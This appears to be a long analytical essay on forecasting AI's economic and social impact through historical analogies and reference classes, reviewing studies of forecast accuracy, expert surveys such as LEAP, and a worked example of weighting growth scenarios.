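The historian Adam Tooze distrusts historical comparisons for a different reason. In his essay *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people turn to history when they feel uncertain and usually find a comforting story, because they know how it ended. They know, for example, that fascism lost and that the nuclear arms race never became a nuclear war. People who compare AI with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs, talk about the laboratory and say much less about Hiroshima. Tooze thinks this habit leads people to underestimate how dangerous and how new their situation is.

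His main example is the Trump administration's comparison of its Genesis Mission, a national AI programme, with the Manhattan Project. In a newspaper column that appeared in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), he says the real difference is who pays and who decides. The bomb project was a model of state-run industrial policy and opened an era of publicly funded research at large universities. AI grew out of private companies' search engines and advertising systems. Those companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race intensified. When their chief executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, people immediately suspect them of protecting their market position, a suspicion nobody had about the physicists at Los Alamos.

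Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project wouldn't have caused a stock market crash. Halting the AI boom probably would, so governments and investors have a strong reason to continue it even if they become alarmed about AI.

Tooze argues well that the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to AI, but his case that AI is new is weaker. AI differs from the bomb in having private owners, borrowed money and an economy that depends on continued building, but it shares these features with the railways of the 1840s and the fibre networks of the 1990s. Tooze partly concedes this when he says the present may be a new mixture of familiar stories. Some historical comparisons are also unsettling. Comparing AI with the railways means investors have to consider the financial panic of 1873, and Hanson's comparison with farming implies that society could change beyond recognition,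 as it did for hunters.

### Earlier claims of a new era

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that people have often called the technology of their own time unprecedented. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They wrote that computers and automatic machines had begun an era as different from the industrial age as that age had been from farming, and that jobs would soon stop being a reliable source of income. Hanson makes almost exactly the same claim about a new mode. Over the five years after the memorandum, US unemployment fell from 5.2 percent to 3.5 percent. Hanson himself recalls people insisting in the 1990s that the old rules didn't apply to dot-com companies.

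Some hopes for AI are much older than the technology. In *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2026) reviews Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, which opens with Yudkowsky's hopes of perfect health and immortality. Alchemists spent centuries looking for an elixir that would provide both.

This record of predictions is a good reason to discount anyone's feeling of living at a turning point, but it is weaker evidence about the machines themselves. Pauling's group was wrong about what the computers of 1964 could do, and their mistake isn't evidence about what AI can do now. The record also leaves out farming and industry, which transformed the world although hardly anyone had predicted either, so it can't show how often such changes occur.

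A better version of the reply accepts that AI is new but denies that society must absorb it in a new way. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow institutions depends on hospitals, courts and companies having changed little, not on AI being like a dynamo. Thompson lists many things about AI that look alarming but are normal for a major technology: investment bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and a dangerous early period before regulators catch up, as in American coal mining and meatpacking. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, he found that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and radiologists' employment and pay were still rising.

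Those figures fit the normal view, but Hanson's model would also predict them shortly before a transition, because a new mode barely affects total output while it is small. In his illustration, the new mode adds less than 0.4 percent to the growth rate in one year and 6 percent in the next, and the economy is doubling every few weeks within about six years.

The reply is strongest while people make the decisions about adoption. A hospital that uses AI to design drugs still has a human ethics board that meets once a month. Hanson expected competition to change this too, by pushing organisations to put fast machine minds in positions of authority and sideline slow human committees. Someone can therefore believe that AI replaces thought and still expect change to take decades, as long as people in firms and governments keep making those decisions. If they hand the decisions over to AI, the delays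 in the history of electricity will be a poor guide, because factory owners themselves decided how to reorganise their factories around electric motors.

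## How accurate forecasts by analogy have been

Researchers can test part of Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about reference classes by asking people to forecast from past cases, then comparing those forecasts with what happened and with the results of other methods. They have done this for pay disputes, government subsidies, films, gadgets, railways and weapons. Analogies usually helped, but forecasters who used them were still often wrong.

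### Picking the outcome of a conflict

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) published the first test of structured analogies, a method in which experts list similar cases, rate them and record their outcomes before anyone derives a forecast. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile bid for a telephone company and a dispute between two countries over a dam, and disguised those that experts might recognise. Experts chose the outcome of each conflict from three to six options. Random guesses would have been right 28 percent of the time.

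The experts came mainly from mailing lists for specialists in conflict or forecasting. Those who relied on their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time. Green reports in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* that novices did almost as well. When experts listed analogies, Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the analogy each expert had rated most similar as the forecast. Those forecasts were right 46 percent of the time.

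| Basis of the forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | 28% |
| Expert's unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Expert recalled one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert recalled two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

A single analogy hardly helped. Experts who found one were right 38 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those who tried to think of analogies and found none. Most people who compare AI with electricity or the web rely on one favourite case, so the 38 percent row describes them better than the 60 percent row.

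The 60 percent figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 23 forecasts, so luck alone could easily move it by 20 points in either direction. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random, so people who can recall several relevant cases may simply be better forecasters. General experience doesn't seem to explain the difference, though, because experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others.

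The experiment gives a good reason to use a fixed rule to turn analogies into a forecast. After the experts had listed their analogies, Green and Armstrong also asked them for their own predictions. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted those analogies. These predictions were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the rule in the same cases.

Accuracy varied widely between conflicts. Forecasts by structured analogy were right 92 percent of the time about the dam and 8 percent of the time about the telephone company, and unaided experts did better than analogies on a nurses' pay dispute. In the conflict closest to technology, a manufacturer had to decide how many plants to build for an expensive new process. Forecasts by structured analogy were right 38 percent of the time in that case, and unaided forecasts 36 percent.

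Forecasting AI's impact on society is harder than forecasting these conflicts in several ways. Green and Armstrong's experts had a short list that included the right answer, but nobody can list four possible societies in 2050 and be confident that one of them is right. The experts also didn't have to say when the outcome would happen, and each conflict depended on a decision that a few people would make fairly soon.

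### Subsidies, investments and films

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested forecasting by analogy on two new policies in a European Union country. One gave university students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Fifty-five experts answered five questions, such as what share of eligible students would buy a laptop. Unlike Green and Armstrong's rule, this version let experts make their own forecasts after listing analogies.

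The average error was 95 percent of the true figure for unaided judgment and 87 percent for analogies, an improvement of 8.4 percent. That gain depends entirely on one question, which asked how many weeks it would take half the eligible students to join. On the other four questions, the average error was about 65 percent without analogies and 72 percent with them. The experts typically recalled only about one analogy each, so Green and Armstrong's results would also suggest little benefit.

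Groups did better. Ten experts used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their error was 27 percent lower than that of unaided judgment. Five other experts met in person, discussed their analogies and agreed on joint forecasts. Their error was 54.4 percent lower than that of unaided judgment. By sharing what they knew, these five found three analogies for one policy and four for the other.

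This was only one group answering five questions, and all five members were highly expert. We can't tell from their success how much of the gain came from the analogies, the discussion, or the choice of people. In Green and Armstrong's experiment, by contrast, experts who discussed the conflicts did no better than those who worked alone.

Investors seem to benefit from considering a larger set of cases. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) studied decisions in private equity, the business of buying and later selling whole companies. It found that a reference class performed better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew well.

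Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* describes a study in which investors forecast returns about 50 percent higher for their own deals than for comparable ones, then lowered their forecasts when they learned of the gap. This shows that their beliefs were inconsistent, but whether the lower forecasts were accurate depends on how the deals turned out. McKinsey describes a similar experiment in which the investment was still under way, so its outcome was not yet known.

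Film revenues allow a clearer test because studios soon learn what a film earned. Lovallo and colleagues forecast them with a method that uses a set of past films and gives more weight to the most similar ones. This method was more accurate than regression models, which estimate how much each feature of a film adds to its revenue. Collins, in *The outside view*, cites the private-equity result as evidence that the power of reference classes in business is "well established". The evidence is encouraging, but companies and films are easy subjects for the method because there are thousands of past cases, and each produces a result in money within a few years.

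### Sales of new electronics

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) ran the test that comes closest to forecasting AI's adoption. In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, they tried to predict US sales of 21 electronic products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones, from the sales of 23 earlier ones, including televisions, fax machines and camcorders.

They used the Bass model, a common formula for the spread of new products:

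new buyers in a year = (p + q × Y/m) × (m − Y)

Here m is the number of people who will eventually buy the product and Y is the number who have already bought it. The value p measures how readily people buy without influence from earlier buyers, and q measures how strongly earlier buyers influence the rest. If p is zero and sales are continuous, the model becomes the logistic curve, with q as the rate r and m as the ceiling K.

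Before launch, a new product has no sales from which a company can estimate p and q, so the company borrows them from older products. Goodwin and colleagues compared several ways to do this and expressed the average error as a percentage of the new product's average yearly sales.

| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known only afterwards | 14% |
| The best single analogy, known only afterwards | 30% |
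| Average of the five most similar products | 53% |
| Average of all 23 earlier products | 53% |
| The most similar product | 65% |
| One earlier product chosen at random | 69% |
| Averages from two published studies | 69% and 103% |

For a product that sold a million units in an average year, the better methods missed by about 530,000 units a year.

Using more analogies improved the forecasts, but most of the improvement came from the first five or six. Choosing products by similarity made little difference. Goodwin and colleagues rated the products on 13 characteristics, including portability, launch date and the number of days an average earner would have to work to buy one. The most similar product did not give significantly better forecasts than one chosen at random, and there was no strong evidence that three or five similar products beat three or five random ones. A better choice of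 analogy could have reduced the error to 30 percent, but nobody had a reliable way to make that choice in advance.

This seems to conflict with Green and Armstrong, whose forecasts were most accurate when they used only the most similar analogy. Accuracy fell to 39 or 40 percent when they combined all the analogies, whichever of four methods they used. But the tasks were different, because sales forecasts are numbers and averaging them lets a product that spread unusually fast offset one that spread slowly, whereas the outcomes of a strike can't be averaged. For a numerical question about AI, such as how fast adoption will rise, Goodwin's result is the better guide.

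Analogies with older products also made forecasts of adoption too slow. Products launched after 1995 had higher values of q, even after Goodwin and colleagues allowed for the newer products' shorter sales records. One of their methods underestimated q by 0.26 on average. On a logistic curve, a forecaster who used 0.30 when the true value was 0.56 would expect the climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling to take almost 15 years instead of about eight. The cause may have been faster word of mouth on the internet or rapidly falling prices. Forecasters in 1995 could not have learned of this change from their analogies.

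A real forecaster's errors would probably be even larger. Goodwin and colleagues took the ceiling m from the new products' actual sales, which a forecaster wouldn't have at launch. They also left out earlier products with fewer than five years of sales figures. They acknowledge that this can cause survivorship bias, because products that failed quickly couldn't serve as analogies.

### Budgets for rail projects

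Reference class forecasting has had its best-known successes in construction. Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper describes the method's first use on a real project, a planned tram line in Edinburgh. In 2004 the promoters expected the line to cost £255 million and added £64 million for unforeseen costs, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup then compared the plan with the cost overruns of past rail projects. Based on those overruns, the promoters needed a budget of £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80 percent chance.

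Edinburgh opened a tram line along much of the same route in 2014, at a cost of £776 million. The reference class forecast was closer than the promoters' forecast, but the final cost was still far above it. Inflation and changes to the plan account for part of the gap, and Ove Arup had warned that its figures were probably too low because the project was at such an early stage.

One tram line can't show how accurate reference class forecasting is in general. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016), Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke used data from real projects to compare it with the standard methods that project managers use. They found it more accurate for both cost and time.

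Construction suits this method unusually well. Governments have built hundreds of railways and bridges and recorded what they cost. Each project ends, and its final cost can then be compared with its budget. The method also starts from an engineer's detailed estimate and only has to correct it for a mistake that planners have kept making for decades. Because the mistake has persisted, old projects remain a good guide to new ones.

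AI has none of these advantages. Depending on the definition, the class of comparable technologies may have only five members, and economists still disagree about how much each contributed to growth. Forecasters also have no standard estimate of AI's effect on society that they could correct by a known percentage. The closest equivalent would be to study how far sellers' past predictions about new technologies differed from the results, which could support a correction to AI companies' own forecasts.

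### Technology forecasts over ten years or more

Reviews of old technology forecasts cover longer periods, but they don't test analogies directly. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked predictions that an event would happen in a particular year. It counted a prediction as correct if the error was no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

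By this standard, about 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14 percent of those for 11 years or more. The rule is more lenient for long forecasts, since a prediction of an event 20 years away can be off by six years and still count as correct. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, note that Fye and colleagues left out forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the 14 percent figure is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050.

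Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on quantitative methods were the most accurate overall and the best at predicting when an event would happen. Experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so adding ten years to every technology forecast is not justified.

A larger follow-up for the US Defense Department checked 1,055 forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion. Most methods beat random guessing. The researchers could check only about half of the forecasts that were specific enough to assess, and the other half may have been more or less accurate.

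Kott and Perconti reached a much more positive conclusion about long-range forecasts. They collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76.

Most of the gap between 76 percent and 14 percent probably comes from differences in scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in a developed country had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use by 2020. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have robotic scouts in 2020, and the first one appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would score the prediction as true, while Fye and colleagues would score it as false because it was 15 years off.

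Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored how widely armies had adopted each technology. That makes sense for deciding which research to fund, but it leaves out most of what people want to know about AI's effect on society. A more serious gap, which they acknowledge, is that they did not count important technologies that nobody predicted, so a forecaster could get a perfect score and still miss the most important invention of the period.

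Predictions about information technology were more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti gave them an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for predictions about technologies with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found a similar pattern in 100 predictions that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communication were right. Albright suggests that computers were already becoming cheaper and more capable at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

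This is encouraging for anyone forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, as long as computing trends continue. It is less useful for forecasting employment or politics, which have no comparable trend. A forecaster could have predicted cheap, powerful computers by 2000 without knowing that US productivity growth would double in 1996 and slow again after 2003.

Some studies do score forecasts of adoption. Kott and Perconti describe a project called TechCast, which asked experts when various technologies would reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries. Forecasts made ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. That is impressive, but the project seems to have relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30 percent.

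### From gadgets to whole societies

None of these studies tests whether an analogy can predict how a technology will change a whole society over several decades. Kott and Perconti wrote in 2018 that there were almost no tests of long-range technology forecasts of any kind. A proper test would need many forecasts by analogy from the 1980s or earlier, each with a date and a measurable outcome. Steven Schnaars evaluated two prominent cases in *Forecasting the Future of Technology by Analogy* (2009), but two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

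The closest substitute is a study of mental health care that Kott and Perconti cite. In 1981 a panel of experts predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would happen over the next 30 years and that the other nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions, or 72 percent, were right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about 5 percent of the time, so the experts probably had some skill. However, they used the Delphi method instead of analogies, and they considered one profession in one country.

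Long-range energy forecasts are a less encouraging precedent. New Space Economy cites a 2002 review of US forecasts from 1950 to 1980, which found that forecasters often underestimated surprises that their models left out. One such surprise was how much more efficiently people used energy after the 1970s oil embargoes. Forecasts about AI have the same problem, since governments and workers will respond to its effects in ways that change the outcome.

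The success rates in these experiments therefore don't apply to AI. Neither Green and Armstrong's 46 percent nor the 60 percent is the chance that AI will turn out like electricity. Some of the practical lessons are more likely to apply, because they are about how people use evidence and depend little on the subject.

The best-supported way to improve these forecasts is to use several past cases. Experts predicting conflicts did better when they could recall two or more, and Goodwin and colleagues found that accuracy improved with more cases, up to about five or six. The benefit may be smaller for AI because the usual precedents are not independent. The web ran on computers, which ran on electricity, and all three spread through much the same group of rich countries. An unusual feature of those countries would bias every forecast in the same direction, and averaging the forecasts would not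 remove that bias.

Before making a forecast, forecasters should also write down how each case turned out and choose a rule for combining the outcomes. Green and Armstrong's experts were less accurate when they departed from what their own analogies implied. A rule can't guarantee a good forecast about AI, but it makes it harder for forecasters to keep looking until they find a precedent that supports what they already believe.

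Analogies to Goodwin's older products also made new ones seem slower to spread than they were, even though only a few decades separated the two groups. A forecaster who estimates AI's speed from factory electrification is relying on a case more than a century old. Recent technologies are a safer guide to speed, but their long-term effects are harder to judge because they are still spreading.

Dividing a long forecast into shorter ones also helps. In Fye and colleagues' study, forecasters were almost three times as accurate up to ten years ahead as beyond that. New Space Economy recommends that anyone making a claim about 2040 say what should be visible by 2028, 2032 and 2036, and revise the forecast if it doesn't appear. For those years, people who compare AI with electricity would do better to predict firms' spending on retraining and reorganisation than productivity growth, because of the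 productivity J-curve.

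## How to choose among rival reference classes

An economist expects AI to raise productivity slowly because electricity did. A software executive answers that the web took only a few years, a sceptic brings up 3D television, and someone else mentions the Industrial Revolution. All four cases are real, but nobody has explained why their own case is a better guide than the others. This is the "reference class tennis" that Yudkowsky complained about in his dispute with Hanson.

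It is easy to argue for rival reference classes because each side can always remember a case that suits it. As Yudkowsky pointed out, people arguing about whether anyone can foresee new things will recall successful or failed predictions, depending on their thesis.

A comment on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* suggests a way to test whether a historical trend is someone's real reason for a forecast. Suppose someone argues that contact between societies has become more peaceful as technology improved, so advanced AIs will trade peacefully with us. They should expect advanced aliens to be peaceful too. If they don't, the trend was probably not their real reason for trusting AIs. Similarly, anyone who cites the dot-com crash to predict a fall in AI shares should also expect people to use AI increasingly during the fall, as they did with the web.

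### Saying which method you mean

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the term "outside view" makes the problem worse. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to a large group of experts, averaging several methods, and distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI progress appears both on this list and on his list of things people call the inside view.

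Experiments support forecasting from reference classes, and his main worry is that people who say "outside view" claim that support for methods the experiments never tested. He asks forecasters to drop both terms and name the exact method.

His advice is useful for debates about AI, where people call several kinds of argument "the outside view" even though different evidence would count against each one. "AI will follow electricity" is an analogy, and it fails if electricity was an unusual case. "Three in four technology booms went bust" uses a reference class, and it fails if the class contains the wrong booms. "Growth has been steady since 1900" extends a trend, and "most economists expect modest gains" relies on expert opinion.

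Some readers thought Kokotajlo's proposed ban went too far. One reviewer objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that nobody should give up those words. Another reader kept using the terms because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. But this reader agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view made the argument sound stronger than it was. Readers of *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a post on using several models at once, discussed a smaller change, from "the outside view" to "an outside view". Kokotajlo called the milder advice to say which method you mean very sensible, but he still preferred a ban. That advice seems sufficient, because once people name their method, others know what to check.

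### Surface and structure

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner gave an influential account of what makes an analogy good. She distinguished surface similarity, where two things look alike or share simple properties, from structural similarity, where their parts are related in the same way, especially by cause and effect. Her best-known example compares an atom to the solar system. In both, a heavy body at the centre attracts lighter ones, which therefore revolve around it. The analogy is useful because of this shared structure, and it doesn't imply that the nucleus is yellow or hot like the sun.

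People are better at recognising that two cases share a causal structure than at recalling a past case that shares it with a new one. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (1993), Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus had people read a set of stories and later gave them new ones. The new stories mostly reminded people of old ones with similar characters and objects. But when asked which pairs of stories supported sound conclusions, people favoured pairs with the same causal structure. So the first technology that someone compares to AI may be one they would reject on reflection.

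An article in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, shows how hard it is to avoid surface matching. The writer rejects the internet as a comparison because AI is not a communications system, railways because AI is not a form of transport, and electricity because AI infrastructure uses energy rather than producing it. But these differences don't matter for every question. An investor worried about overbuilding needs cases in which companies borrowed heavily to build ahead of demand, and railways are a good one.

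The writer prefers to compare AI with the chemical industry of the late nineteenth century, partly because chemists combined elements in new ways and AI combines data in new ways. That similarity is also superficial. The article gives a better reason, which is that chemistry affected every sector of the economy. But electricity did too, so by that standard the writer should also have accepted electricity as an analogy.

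### Which features matter for which forecast

To compare structure, forecasters can list the features that determined how quickly earlier technologies spread and how large their effects were. The entries below are rough judgments, and people could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Feature | Factory electricity | Web | Social media | 3D television (a fad) | Industrial Revolution | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
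| Equipment a new user needs | Motors, wiring, often a new building | PC and modem, which many already owned | Nothing beyond a PC or phone | New television and glasses | Engines, machines, mills | Nothing beyond a PC or phone |
| Cost to try | High | Low | Free | Price of a new set | Very high | Free, or a monthly fee |
| Reorganisation before it pays off | Large | Small for readers, large for shops | Small | None | Large | Small for one person, probably large for a firm |
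| Early regulation | Light, then controls on prices | Light | Light | Light | Light, then factory laws | Light in most office work, strict in medicine |
| Ability to do the work itself | Low: it powers the machines | Low | Low | None | High in spinning and weaving | High in some office tasks, low in others |
| Effect on research | New instruments and industries | Faster sharing of results | Small | None | Gradual growth in engineering knowledge | Does some of the research, including research on AI |

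How fast people start using a technology depends mostly on what equipment they need and how much it costs to try. In both respects, AI is almost identical to social media and very different from factory electricity. The timing of productivity gains depends more on reorganisation and regulation, and in those respects AI in a large firm looks much more like electricity, or like the web in retail.

For jobs, the most important feature is whether the technology can do the work itself. Among the five precedents, only the machines of the Industrial Revolution did so on a large scale. Britain had more than 200,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s and only about 10,000 by 1860, because power looms had replaced them. Total employment grew over the same period, so this case is evidence that AI could shrink particular occupations, but not that it would cause mass unemployment.

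The effect on research matters most when forecasting whether growth could speed up. None of the five precedents did research on its own successor. A forecaster who expects AI to do this on a large scale can't use the table to estimate how much growth would follow, and has to reason from causes instead.

### Different questions need different analogies

British railways gained passengers in the late 1840s while their shares lost most of their value, so predicting that AI will be "like the railways" means predicting both growing use and heavy losses for investors. Social media is also a mixed precedent, because it spread quickly and may have slightly worsened students' mental health but had no visible effect on productivity.

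Choosing a separate class for each question makes more sense. For adoption speed, the best class is probably other software that people could try for free on devices they already owned. Investors should look at past booms that involved large construction programmes. The table omits the features that matter to them: how much the builders borrowed, how far revenue lagged behind spending, and how easily rivals could offer the same product.

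The right reference class depends on which harm is being forecast. A company that sells advertisements in a free chatbot has the same incentives as a social media company, so social media is a good guide to how the company might treat users. It is little help in forecasting attacks that use AI to break into a power station, because advertising has nothing to do with that risk.

Electricity and information technology are the natural starting points for forecasting AI's effect on growth over the next decade or so, but they lead to different forecasts. In a Kent Clark Center survey of economists, Karl Whelan of University College Dublin doubted that anyone can know whether AI's effect will be large. He asked whether AI is a greater leap than the internet, whose substantial boost to productivity seemed to fade after a few years.

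Choosing a class for each question gives people more chances to pick the class they like. One safeguard is to write down the feature that justifies each class before looking up how its members turned out. The choices also have to be consistent with each other. A forecaster who uses social media to predict that nearly everyone will use AI, and 3D television to predict that AI companies will have no revenue, has to explain why so many users would pay nothing.

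### Makrehchi's three lenses

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), Masoud Makrehchi, an engineer at Ontario Tech University, tries to give each question its own analogy. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology for risk, because both can cause irreversible harm and have civilian and military uses, and with the Industrial Revolution for economic transformation. For continuity, meaning how the industry develops and who gets access, Makrehchi treats AI as the next step after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone.

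The nuclear comparison is the most careful of the three because Makrehchi identifies a structural difference that limits it and adjusts his advice to fit, as anyone using an analogy should. Building a bomb requires rare materials and large facilities, while anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public. He therefore concludes that treaties like those used for arms control may be too slow for AI.

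The other two lenses overlap more than Makrehchi allows. Both cover how AI will change working life, but the Industrial Revolution took generations, and mobile phones reached most of the world within a few decades. Makrehchi calls the lenses complementary and offers no rule for which one to follow when they disagree. He gives no weights or probabilities, and he doesn't check how well any of the three would have predicted earlier technologies.

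His claim that societies have always absorbed such shocks also suffers from survivorship bias. For example, he writes that evolving states and markets absorbed the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. But the Aztec and Inca states both fell within about 80 years of Columbus's first voyage.

Makrehchi's five tests for whether AI has left the normal pattern are more useful than the lenses. Forecasters should watch:

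- whether simple trends still predict how well models perform
- whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- whether schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months

These tests would help settle reference class tennis because they describe what each side should expect to see, but they need more precise thresholds. If AI made research ten times faster while people still approved every step, nothing unusual would show up on the self-improvement test as he words it.

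### How experts rank AI against earlier technologies

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has asked experts to make this comparison in numbers. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They also surveyed 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

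In the first survey, in summer 2025, panellists gave the probability that AI's impact by the end of 2040 would be at each level of a scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. The scale ranks technologies by impact and, as on the Richter scale for earthquakes, each level is much larger than the one below. Level 6 is a technology of the year, such as the video recorder. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards or social media. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity or cars. Level 9 includes farming and the Industrial Revolution, and Level 10 is an event comparable to the rise of humans.

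The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel answered again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The table shows average probabilities.

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Public, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below (social media or less) | 37% | 30% | 34.5% | 57% |
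| Level 8 (electricity) | 31% | 35% | 34% | 21% |
| Level 9 or 10 (Industrial Revolution or more) | 32% | 35% | 31.5% | 22% |

Different people can answer each survey, so the best evidence that people changed their minds comes from those who answered both. Among them, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the single most likely level rose from 38 to 53 percent. The next survey, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophic risks.

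The experts ranked importance, so their answers don't imply that AI will follow electricity's timetable. ChatGPT will be 18 years old in 2040. About 18 years after Edison's electricity business began, electric motors supplied around 5 percent of American factory power. An expert who expects AI to matter as much as electricity by 2040 therefore expects it to become important much faster than electricity did.

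The researchers told panellists that they would not score these answers because the question is inherently subjective, and they gave prizes for thoughtful explanations instead. Wording also matters in surveys like this one. Murphy and colleagues reported a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that respondents were estimating what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone could answer 23 percent while being certain that most of the panel would choose something else. Panellists gave probabilities directly for the question about earlier technologies, so it doesn't have this problem.

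### A worked mixture

A forecaster who can't choose one analogy can use several and weight each by the probability that AI will turn out that way. The figures below are made up to show the arithmetic. The boost is the number of percentage points AI adds to yearly growth.

| If AI resembles | Boost to growth | Weight | Boost × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in its early decades | 0.4 | 40% | 0.16 |
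| Information technology | 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| A fad | 0 | 15% | 0 |
| A growth break, such as farming or industry | 10 | 5% | 0.50 |
| **Mean** | | 100% | **1.06** |

Nearly half of the mean comes from the growth break, which has a weight of 5 percent. If the forecaster moves another 5 points from electricity to the growth break, the mean rises from 1.06 to 1.54. Moving those points to information technology instead would raise it by only 0.03. The forecast is therefore sensitive to whether the growth break gets 5 or 10 percent, a difference few people can judge by intuition.

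Growth also compounds, so after ten years at these rates, ignoring all other growth, output would be 4 percent higher in the electricity case and 159 percent higher in the growth-break case. The growth break then accounts for 58 percent of the average gain.

The median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, is 0.4 with the original weights. If the growth break added 27 points instead of 10, enough to raise 3 percent growth to the 30 percent that Davidson calls explosive, the mean would rise to 1.91 but the median would still be 0.4. The median isn't always stable, though. After the 5-point shift, exactly half of the probability is at 0.4 or below, so any value from 0.4 to 1 would serve as the median.

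Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still seem to disagree, because one reports the median and the other the mean. A finance ministry that wants a single growth figure for its budget would do better with the median. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for extreme change can't ignore the 5 percent case, which the median leaves out. Most planners would do better to look at all four cases separately, since a pension system designed for growth of 1.54 points would fit none of them.

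### Where the weights could come from

Ideally the weights would be base rates. We can estimate these for some questions, such as how often technology booms go bust, but history contains too few growth breaks to estimate a base rate for them.

A panel such as LEAP is an alternative, but its levels don't translate into growth rates. Using the experts' 35 percent for Levels 9 and 10 as the weight on a growth break would add 3.5 points to the mean from that case alone. British output per person grew by less than 1 percent a year in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, which is Silver's example of Level 9, so an expert could choose that level and still expect only a modest boost to growth.

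Averaging a panel's answers also loses information. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that an average of well-calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. Suppose two experts start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 80 percent. Their average is 80 percent, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should be about 94 percent sure.

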